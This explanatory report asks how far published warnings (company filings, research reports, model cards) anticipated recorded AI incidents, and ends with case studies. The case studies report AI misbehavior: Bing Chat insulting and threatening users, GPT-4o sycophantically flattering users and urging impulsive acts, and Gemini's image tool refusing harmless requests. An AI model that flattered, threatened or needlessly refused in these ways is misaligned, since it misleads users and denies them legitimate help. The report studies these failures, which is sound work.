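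The speech recognition case shows how much can depend on the categories. In March 2020, Stanford researchers reported that systems from five companies got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft, one of the five, had warned investors that AI datasets might "contain biased information". Many people would have accepted that warning as a match, but it didn't count because the codebook files it under discrimination and treats worse performance for one group as a separate risk type.

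Companies in the other half of the incidents may have disclosed the risk later. The comparison ends with the next quarterly or annual report, usually within a few months, so a company that added the risk two years later still counts as never having disclosed it.

### From any AI harm to a specific warning

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with looser matches. When they matched by risk domain, they found that companies had named the harm both before and after 997 incidents. The totals imply that companies had named it only beforehand for another seven, which makes 1,004 of 1,901, or 53%. If any earlier warning about AI harm counts, such as a copyright warning before a car crash, the figure is 1,352, or 71%.

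| What counts as a match | Incidents anticipated | Share anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI harm | 1,352 | 71% |
| Same risk domain | 1,004 | 53% |
| Same risk type | 852 | 45% |
| Specific warning (extrapolated) | about 410 to 460 | about 22% to 24% |

In 549 incidents (29%), the warning was missing because none of the companies involved had named any AI harm. In another 500 (26%), at least one had named some AI harm, but not the type that occurred. Among incidents where at least one company had named an AI harm, 63% were of a type that one of them had named.

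The figure for specific warnings does not come from the study itself. It is an extrapolation from the sample of 94 matches that two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, checked. The models also marked each match as specific or, if the warning covered all of the company's AI or a different system, as general. Opus found 46 specific matches and Fable found 51. The sample came from the 44.5% of incidents in which companies had named the risk type both before and after, so the calculation is:

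44.5% × 46/94 ≈ 22%

44.5% × 51/94 ≈ 24%

With only 94 matches, the true share could be from about 17% to 29% because of sampling error alone. No person checked which matches were specific. The calculation also assumes that incidents without a matching risk type had no specific warning. That is probably close to the truth, but a company might have described the danger in a passage on defective products that never mentions AI, which would make the true share higher.

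Two examples show how the warnings differ in quality. Microsoft told investors in August 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed". That sentence was still in force in January 2023, and it counts as the warning for Bing Chat, a chatbot that later produced false statements in long conversations. Microsoft wrote it more than four years before releasing Bing Chat, and it would fit almost any failure of any AI system. Tesla told investors in February 2021 that its vehicles had been in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury", and that it expected more. That warning described both the product and the harm when a Model X running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit five police officers. Because Tesla was partly reporting crashes that had already happened, the warning is better evidence that it expected more of them than that it foresaw a new kind of failure.

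Much of the estimate depends on Tesla, which accounted for 26 of the 46 specific matches that Opus found. Judging by the other 20, specific warnings from all the other companies combined preceded only about 9% of the 1,901 incidents. Of Alphabet's 27 matches in the sample, 5 were specific. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which repeat a few broad sentences from year to year, accounted for 36 of the 43 general matches.

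### Which harms companies name

The share of incidents that companies anticipated also varied with the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped false information, lack of robustness and attacks on the AI system as "system failures". Companies had named the risk type beforehand in 62% of these 796 incidents, but in 1% of the 169 incidents classed as "social system harms", which include disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and centralization of power. None of the 65 incidents that damaged the information ecosystem was of a type that the company had named before or after the incident.

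This contrast is partly due to the narrow categories. When the researchers matched by broader domain, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. The share of social system harms that companies had named neither before nor after the incident then fell from 98% to 58%, still well above the 33% for system failures.

Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is money. A car crash can lead to a recall and a lawsuit, and people who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can file complaints. When an algorithm damages public debate, the harm is spread over so many people that hardly anyone has a claim. The fraud incidents support this explanation. In 42% of them, companies named the risk neither before nor after the incident, although scams are an obvious danger on large platforms. The victims bear most of the loss, and US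 law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. The researchers could not test the explanation directly because they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost the companies.

Companies differ just as much. Tesla had named the risk type before 93% of its incidents, Alphabet before 44%, Meta before 41%, Apple before 17% (12 of 72) and Amazon before 5% (8 of 150). The average outside the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents was 17%. Companies had named the risk type before 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied to others, compared with 24% of incidents in which they only used someone else's system.

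### Why the share doubled after 2022

Companies had named the risk type in advance for 28% of incidents before 2023 (222 of 790) and 57% from 2023 on (630 of 1,111). Most of those 222 earlier incidents involved unreliable systems or people trusting them too much, which Tesla had warned about since February 2016. All 36 system failures from 2016 to 2019 that count as disclosed involved Tesla.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what companies wrote. At the end of that year, 13% of the companies in the study named some AI harm in their filings. Two years later 46% did, and by the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. Only one company had warned about AI in cyberattacks and weapons by the end of 2022, but 45% did by 2026.

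Companies rarely added these warnings because of their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company named a risk type for the first time. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024, during annual-report season. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous 12 months, but in 98% of cases another company had had one in that period. "Anticipated" in this study therefore means that a company wrote the warning before its own incident, though usually after others had seen the problem and often after it had been in the news.

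Companies also seldom made a warning more precise after it came true. They had named the type of incident both before and after it happened in 845 cases. In 378 of these, they left the passage unchanged, and in 368 they changed it without adding anything about the risk. They added information about the risk in 66 cases, mentioned the technology, product or harm in 23, and reported the incident in the remaining 10. After the Instagram takeovers, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" in a statement about new vulnerabilities from its AI projects, but did not mention the takeovers.

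The doubling is weak evidence of better foresight because the lists of risks also grew longer. In January 2024, Alphabet named eight of the 24 risk types in a single passage, including all three types of system failure. It kept the passage almost unchanged in its next annual report, so for about two years every system failure at Alphabet automatically counted as anticipated. This affects the overall result because Alphabet was involved in 165 of the 307 system failures from 2024 to 2026 that count as disclosed.

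### What the shuffling test rules out

The gap between system failures and social system harms could reflect which companies were involved and when, rather than the kind of harm. That would happen if the companies that listed the most AI risks had mostly system failures, while social system harms occurred mostly at companies that listed none, or in the years before any company did.

The shuffling test addresses this possibility. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types within each company and year, so that a car crash might be labeled "disinformation", for example. They did this 1,000 times and counted the matches each time.

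| Incidents | Actually anticipated | Anticipated after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |

The gap between the two groups is 61 percentage points. After shuffling, it is 25 points, which comes from the mix of companies and years. Most of the actual gap must therefore come from which harms the companies chose to name. The same pattern appears within single companies. Alphabet had named the type of 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and none for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta.

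The test does not show that the companies' 45% is better than chance. Shuffling leaves each company with the same risk types and nearly the same filings in a given year, so the total number of matches can hardly change. Measuring the chance match for the whole sample would require comparing each company's warnings with other companies' incidents. If Microsoft's warnings matched Amazon's incidents as well as Microsoft's own, they would reflect no particular knowledge of Microsoft's products. Allmendinger and colleagues report no such comparison, and without it, the 45% measures how broad the warnings are.

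### What a warning or a silence shows

Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC, doubts that risk sections reveal much about what managers expect. As a commissioner in 2005, he supported the rule that brought risk factors into annual reports, expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now one of the longest in the average report. In a 2026 speech published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he called it a disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers" and asked whether its main purpose was to protect companies in court.

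If so, a match may only mean that a lawyer was thorough. Something similar seems to have happened with cybersecurity. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to have breaches later, but this link weakened after 2011, when SEC guidance led companies to include such warnings regardless of their actual risk.

A missing disclosure is just as hard to interpret. Amazon's lawyers, for example, may have judged that the bear-repellent accident would not matter to investors in a company of that size. A business that uses AI from a supplier may rely on a general warning about defective products. Companies also have less legal reason to disclose than one might expect, because investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main rule against securities fraud, although the SEC can still act. But a company that describes a risk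 as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors, and the SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, among others. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the 950 incidents without a matching disclosure surprised the companies involved.

Companies also describe AI risks mainly as risks to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company, through fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. Such warnings can fit the right risk category but give little idea of who might get hurt.

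The 1,901 incidents are also not representative of the full record. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full record but only 8% of the comparison, because records of scams and deepfakes often identify no company behind the AI. System safety's share rises from 13% to 30%. The comparison therefore gives extra weight to failures of a company's own products, which companies are relatively good at naming. The 852 anticipated incidents are only about 9% of the full 9,001, which shows how little of the record securities filings can cover. That figure is no better as an estimate, because nobody knows what most of the other organizations and people had foreseen.

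Several of the most important AI developers are also missing. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues also ran the comparison with companies that supplied only a component, such as the language model in another firm's product. This added 53 incidents and barely changed the results, but suppliers that file no reports were still excluded.

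Anthropic began to fill this gap on October 26, 2026, when it published the prospectus for its planned share sale, too late for the study. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risk factors, including AI-built weapons and systems that act on their own. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that it also covers job losses and the concentration of power, but mentions people relying too much on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions people losing their skills. With a list this long, a large share of Anthropic's future incidents will count as anticipated by risk type. OpenAI has also applied to sell shares, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the public has no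 warnings from that filing to compare with later incidents.

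## Research papers and model cards compared with recorded harms

Company filings show what lawyers thought investors should know, which can be very different from what experts had foreseen. For example, only one company in the filings study had warned about AI in cyberattacks and weapons by the end of 2022, although researchers had described AI-assisted hacking in detail almost five years earlier.

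Researchers publish warnings about AI in papers and reports, and developers publish them in model cards. Rao and colleagues (2025), whose study is described below, compared both with an incident database without considering dates. It therefore helps to look first at a few documents with clear dates and at what happened after they appeared.

### What researchers predicted in 2018

In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how people could deliberately use AI to do harm. It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and it excluded accidents and mass unemployment.

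They often started from an existing crime and considered what limited it. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a message tailored to one victim, often posing as a friend or colleague. It works better than bulk scam email, but someone has to research each victim. If AI did that work, more criminals could target more people, perhaps in languages they didn't speak.

Other crimes were limited by human ability. Few people can imitate a particular voice convincingly, but software was becoming able to, and Brundage and colleagues saw "no obvious reason" why its output could not become indistinguishable from a real recording. They also thought chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat".

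These were real predictions of harm, although the technology already existed in early forms. The paper reported no known, publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, but it noted that some of its scenarios were already happening in a limited way.

The voice prediction was confirmed about 18 months later, in August 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported that fraudsters had used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found several companies that had lost money to fake versions of their executives. They also cite a 2023 case in which Hong Kong police arrested six people in a crackdown on a group that applied for loans using deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of a person. Deepfake fraud was a foreseen harm even at the most specific level, because the 2018 report had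 named both the impersonation and the kind of system that would make it possible.

Brundage and colleagues also expected realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory comments. In June 2023, four months after their five-year period ended, the Kremlin said that hackers had broadcast a fake address by President Putin on Russian radio stations. This was the harm they had described, although they had expected it in video.

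A fair score would count the report's other scenarios as well as its successes, which are easy to pick out afterward. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. In another, ransomware locks tens of millions of people out of their phones and laptops. Brundage and colleagues offered these as illustrations and said that some might not be possible within five years.

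### DeepMind's list of observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research lab, produced a broader list that also covered unintended harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes 21 risks in six areas. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The categories later became the basis for the MIT repository's seven domains.

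The revised version of the list, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), is useful for studying anticipation because it labels a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was none but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. The researchers found the risks by holding workshops to imagine what could go wrong, then searching the literature for anything they had missed.

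"Observed" does not mean that anyone had been hurt. Often the evidence was a laboratory test that made a model produce biased or false text. An observed risk can therefore still be a warning of a later incident. The 2022 version lists ten risks as anticipated:

- Inferring private facts about people
- Helping to write malicious code
- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation
- Surveillance and censorship
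- Unsafe reliance on chatbots that seem human
- Chatbots that draw private information out of users
- Chatbots that deceive or manipulate users
- Greater inequality and worse jobs
- Damage to creative work
- Unequal access to the benefits

The June 2022 taxonomy of language model risks still listed fraud as anticipated, nearly three years after the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice. The taxonomy covered only language models, so this was not a mistake, but it shows that a harm already recorded for one kind of system can still be a prediction for another.

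The table compares four of DeepMind's warnings with later events. The first three events come from the incidents that Li and colleagues collected.

| Warning | Published | What followed | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may pass off a model's text as their own, for example to cheat on an exam | June 2022 | Students used generative AI to cheat | Same harm, same kind of system |
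| Language models may undermine creative work | December 2021 | An AI-generated picture won a state fair's art competition in 2022, which angered artists | Similar harm, different kind of system |
| Users may put too much trust in chatbots that seem human | June 2022 | A chatbot persuaded a woman to euthanize her dog | Same kind of system, but unclear whether the advice was wrong |
| Language models may produce insults and threats, even after harmless prompts | June 2022 | Gemini told a student to die in November 2024 | Same harm, same kind of system |

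More than two years before the Gemini incident, researchers at Alphabet's own lab warned that a language model's insults and threats could cause psychological harm. Their warning was much more specific than Alphabet's filings, which told investors only about "harmful content". The researchers also cited a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 whether a fictional patient should kill themselves, and it replied, "I think you should." The fictional patient had raised the subject of suicide, whereas the student using Gemini had asked for help with homework, but the warning about harmless prompts also applies to the student's case.

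The incident therefore matches at the specific level only if Alphabet's published research counts as well as its filings. Both documents came from the same corporate group, but different people wrote them for different audiences.

When compiling DeepMind's list, Weidinger and colleagues also deliberately left out harms from training, risks that depended on a specific application or on much more advanced models, and risks from systems that combine language with images or other media. They expected to have missed other risks that would become apparent only over time.

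### What developers write in model cards

A model card should be a good place to find specific warnings, because its author knows the model. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and looked for sections about risks, limitations, bias or misuse.

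Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a risk section, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Most contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the standard template blank. About 2% of cards (9,668) named an actual risk. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in 2022. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are modified versions of older ones, with card text reused from them.

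Some of the remaining warnings are precise enough to test, such as that a model struggles with texts longer than 128 tokens (pieces of words) or is biased "toward anime female characters". Others, such as "makes mistakes", are nearly useless. One developer of a text-to-video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces". This could refer to deepfake fraud, fake pornography or political disinformation, or it could just describe the model's intended use.

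The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT repository. They compared these with two other sources:

- 967 risks from research and industry documents, which an earlier version of the MIT repository had collected
- 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025

GPT-4o classified each incident and each developer's risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. For the research risks, they used the labels that MIT's human coders had already assigned.

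| Risk domain | Developers' mentions | Research risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% with the row below | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | About 40% with the row above | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
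| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about bias and poor performance, which they can see when they test a model. These two domains account for 81% of their mentions and 51% of the incidents. Most of their warnings about capability concern a lack of robustness, which is also the most common system failure among the incidents.

Developers underrepresent misuse more than any other category. It makes up 22% of the incidents, including 15% for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but only 4% of the risks they mention. Socioeconomic harm makes up 18% of the risks researchers discuss but 4% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues don't conclude that researchers overstate this risk, because incident databases capture few harms that develop slowly.

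### Why a neglected risk can still be an anticipated one

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook misuse and misinformation. They suggest that these harms are difficult to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behavior. The 2018 report is strong evidence against that explanation. Criminals adopt tools that bring in more money, so researchers could predict the kind of harm without knowing who would commit it or when.

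The gap is also small for researchers. Misuse makes up 17% of the 967 research risks (roughly 160 entries), five percentage points below its share of incidents. Some of that difference may come from the labeling. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the research risks, it put 32 of them, about 3% of the total, under misuse when MIT's coders had placed them elsewhere. If GPT-4o labeled incidents the same way, this could account for up to three of the five points.

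The developers' gap is too large to explain this way, but it partly reflects which models are on Hugging Face. About 62% of the models in the sample are language models, while Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video. Copying also affects the developers' shares, because Rao and colleagues counted every mention, including duplicates. A standard sentence about bias is counted again each time someone copies a popular model's card.

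A more fundamental problem is that the comparison measures how much emphasis a risk gets, not whether it was anticipated. If a 2018 research report lists deepfake fraud as one of 50 risks, fraud gets only 2% of the report's attention, but the report still anticipates every deepfake fraud from 2019 on. A 2025 report that devotes half its entries to fraud anticipates none of the cases before 2025. Shares also have to add up to 100%, so researchers who add ten environmental risks to their list will appear to care less about fraud, even if they removed nothing about it.

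The study also doesn't check whether the warnings came before the harms. Its incidents include the bear-repellent accident of December 2018, but many of its model cards are for models released years later. If a developer read about an accident and then added a warning, the warning would match a recorded harm even though the developer hadn't foreseen it. Ruling this out would require comparing dates, as the filings study does.

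The percentages still indicate which risks developers direct readers' attention to. Someone who chose a model in 2024 by reading its card would probably have learned about bias and errors, if the card included any risks at all, and very little about how people might use the model to harm others.

### How 499 generative-AI incidents fitted the existing categories

Li and colleagues started with incidents and checked whether earlier classifications could describe them. From the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, they selected 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers practiced together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They could assign each incident up to two kinds of harm and any number of causes, which the study calls failure modes.

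The existing lists of harms worked well. Li and colleagues combined a later version of the DeepMind taxonomy with a 2024 taxonomy from AIAAIC into a list of 41 harms in 12 categories. Their one major revision was to turn privacy violations from a single harm into a category. They also altered several other definitions.

Only one harm was entirely new. Li and colleagues call it "overburdening ecosystems", which happens when AI-generated material floods a place that people use for creative or productive work. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online. Earlier authors had warned that AI might devalue human creativity over the long term, but not that editors would soon receive more submissions than they could read.

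The existing list of causes needed much more work. Li and colleagues started from an earlier classification of engineering failures, but in many of their incidents the system had worked and someone had used it badly or maliciously. They therefore added failure modes for how people use AI. They also split a broad category of implementation failures into three, one of which is hallucination.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 499 |
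|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Design | Poor-quality training data | 25 | 5% |
| Design | Demands on resources | 3 | 1% |
| Development and testing | Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Development and testing | Failure to meet users' expectations, such as gibberish | 36 | 7% |
| Development and testing | Misbehavior after adversarial prompts | 19 | 4% |
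| Development and testing | Failure of safety measures | 13 | 3% |
| Development and testing | Failure of common sense | 2 | Under 1% |
| Release | Use that the developer failed to anticipate | 6 | 1% |
| Release | Unclear capabilities or limits | 3 | 1% |
| Use | Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Use | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Use | Improper use, such as unchecked professional work | 23 | 5% |
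| Use | Dispute over whether someone used AI | 7 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have several causes. For instance, when a lawyer submits invented cases to a court, both hallucination and improper use contribute. Of the 499 incidents, 301 (60%) involved at least one problem with how someone used the system.

A gap in one list of risks shows only that the list had a different focus. The original list of engineering failures did not cover these 301 incidents, but the 2018 report had covered malicious use, the largest part of the group, and the DeepMind taxonomy had mentioned passing off AI-generated text as one's own.

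The 1% figure for unanticipated use counts only incidents in which the coders judged that a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of its system, so it doesn't measure how many incidents were unforeseen. The coders had to rely on public reports, which rarely show what a developer considered before release. The label also doesn't apply to a system that fails in an unexpected way during ordinary use.

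Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or the target of a scam. Developers write model cards for people who plan to use the model, which may be another reason the cards miss so much misuse. An earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found instead that most of the harm fell on users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but reporting bias may also contribute, because deepfakes make good news stories and companies have little reason to publicize the problems they find during testing.

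DeepMind's taxonomy covers only language-model risks, which limits how many of the incidents it could include. Of the 499 incidents in the sample, 219 (44%) came from systems that produce text. Another 62 came from systems with several kinds of output, some of which might count. Even a perfect taxonomy of language-model risks could therefore contain a specific warning for at most 281 of the incidents (56%).

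### Systems that simply did not work

Li and colleagues started from an engineering classification that traces back to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). That paper argued that debates about AI ethics often skipped the more basic question of whether a system worked at all. A hiring tool that can't predict job performance, for example, harms applicants even if it treats every group equally. The paper used case studies to classify the ways AI systems fail to function and, according to Li and colleagues, reviewed 283 publicly reported incidents.

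If they were right, we would expect published warnings to concentrate on bias and misuse and neglect plain malfunction. The DeepMind taxonomy fits that description, because none of its six areas covers systems that break or perform badly. The MIT repository later added a seventh domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, 24% of the incidents fall in that domain.

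Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' warnings with the DeepMind scheme, which has no category for technical faults. GPT-4o placed warnings about such faults under "representation and toxicity", which raised that category to 62% of the total. A warning that a model can't handle long texts could thus end up in the same category as a warning about racist output. Readers who saw only the final table would think that the scheme had a suitable category for every warning.

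But plain malfunction was already a well-known risk. The seventh domain accounts for 37% of developers' mentions and appears in three quarters of the documents in the later version of the MIT repository. Raji and colleagues' criticism applies to what ethicists, journalists and policymakers emphasized, and doesn't show that engineers were surprised when their systems failed.

### Nearly every incident fits a known category

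Nearly all incidents fit a known category on today's lists. Rao and colleagues placed their 869 incidents in the seven domains, and Li and colleagues needed only one new harm among 41. About 76% of incidents would have fit the six areas of the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy, and the other 24% fall in the domain that MIT added later.

These figures are close to an upper bound on the share of incidents that were anticipated, because requiring a more specific match or an earlier warning can only lower it. In the filings study, which checked the dates, companies had named the risk type before only 45% of their incidents.

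The way researchers build and apply categories also raises the figure. Rao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose one of seven domains for every incident, with no option for "none of these". Some categories were also partly derived from incidents. The AIAAIC taxonomy was tested on 39 incident reports, and the privacy harms that Li and colleagues adopted came from a review of 321 incidents. When a category was created from reports of similar incidents, an incident that fits it isn't evidence of foresight.

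Even a category that existed before an incident may give little indication of what would go wrong. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that general taxonomies are too broad for assessing individual risks, since false information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user is writing fiction.

The dated documents provide a lower bound to go with this upper bound, at least for generative AI. The 2018 report covered malicious use, which was involved in 198 of the 499 incidents. The earliest examples that Li and colleagues cite are from 2019. If the rest also happened after February 2018, the report anticipated the risk domain of about 40% of the incidents. Adding DeepMind's warnings about false information, bias and toxic language would raise the share considerably, but calculating by how much would require dating and matching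 each incident.

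## Chatbot and coding-agent failures traced to earlier warnings

Comparing lists of risks with hundreds of incidents doesn't show how closely the warnings matched the actual failures. For some incidents, the developer, a court or journalists have published what went wrong, so we can check whether anyone had warned of that particular failure and, if so, ask why the warning didn't prevent it.

The eight cases below involve released chatbots, image generators and coding agents. The failures became public between 2023 and 2026, and each has a published account of its cause, though some are only a few sentences long. The list excludes failures inside test environments, such as those of the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. The sample is small and hand-picked from well-known failures, so its counts are not an estimate for all incidents. Companies tend to explain a failure only after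 it has embarrassed them in public, and less publicized failures may have had fewer warnings.

Besides the level of match, it matters in each case whether the developer had named the risk in its public documents, such as a system card or usage policy, and whether its pre-release tests covered the failure.

### Bing Chat's hostile conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, users shared conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him, and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

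Microsoft suggested two causes in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post published about a week after the launch. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

Researchers had described this kind of behavior years earlier. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) listed three dangers of chatbots: producing offensive content, going along with a user's harmful statements, and giving unsafe advice in an emergency. They named the first danger after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted racist and sexist messages. They also cited a 2018 experiment in which even chatbots trained on filtered data could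 seem flirtatious and sometimes answered abuse with aggression. Bing later showed both behaviors.

A more direct warning came on November 23, 2022, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude. When the user mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that the user was "alone and powerless". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing and that it had been testing the chatbot in India since late 2020. The thread has disappeared from the forum, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix responses of this kind.

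Microsoft did test for harmful responses. According to its report *The new Bing* (April 2023), it began red-teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, and a team then ran many rounds of red-teaming on Bing itself before the preview. But Microsoft writes that it learned about the effect of very long sessions only during the preview. In an interview published by Microsoft, one of its researchers recalled having to expand the company's framework for measuring harm to handle "dynamic conversations".

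Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The complaint from India partly supports his claim, because a member of the public found the behavior. But it also means Microsoft could have known about the behavior more than two months before the launch.

### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or of America's founders, it sometimes showed Black, Asian or Native American people. It also refused some harmless requests. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

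Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't show people of only one ethnicity. The adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

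Google was trying to correct the known tendency of image generators to reproduce stereotypes. OpenAI had tried a similar remedy in 2022, when it changed its image generator DALL·E 2 to show more diverse people whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. That rule doesn't account for prompts such as "a German soldier from 1943", which don't mention race but describe a historical setting that largely determines it.

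OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published four months before Gemini's failure, described the side effects of such remedies. ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before passing them to the image generator, partly to make the people in the images more diverse. OpenAI warned that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". In early versions, the rewriting had sometimes added people to scenes or given human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI also tested whether the system added race and gender only to prompts that needed them.

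Whether this counts as a specific warning is debatable. OpenAI had described the same kind of remedy and the same basic fault, a picture that no longer fits the request, but it had not mentioned historical scenes or the offense they might cause.

No earlier Google document seems to describe the side effect. Google cofounder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Chief executive Sundar Pichai promised "robust evals and red-teaming" in a staff memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024). However, the failure would count as anticipated by the standard of the filings study, because Alphabet had warned investors about inaccuracies and discrimination on January 31, only a day or two before the feature's launch.

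### Air Canada's false promise of a refund

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

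Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. In February 2024, a tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

This finding assigns legal responsibility but doesn't explain what caused the error, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may have invented the policy, as language models sometimes do, or repeated a scripted answer that an employee had written badly.

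In December 2021, 11 months before the Air Canada conversation, DeepMind's list of language-model risks warned that false information could cause material harm to people who relied on it. If the airline's chatbot was a language model, this was a fairly specific warning. If it used a script, only the type of harm matches. Nothing is publicly known about the airline's tests, and the airline doesn't seem to have warned customers about this risk beforehand.

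### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also, more dangerously, validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

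Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy, and they had warned about it for almost four years. In July 2021, Dinan and colleagues imagined a companion chatbot that "always tells people what they most want to hear", even if this reinforced unhealthy, addictive patterns. They asked whether such a system would need to be "regulated like a drug". That September, Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* described "sycophant models", which single-mindedly pursue human approval. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022.

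Later research looked for the cause in training. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's responses, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported sycophancy in several assistants trained with human feedback. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how 23 features of the responses affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, but the training also encouraged truthful responses.

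More recent evidence suggests that ordinary comparisons between responses may push a model only slightly toward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human judgments and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and people often preferred agreement most strongly where it was appropriate.

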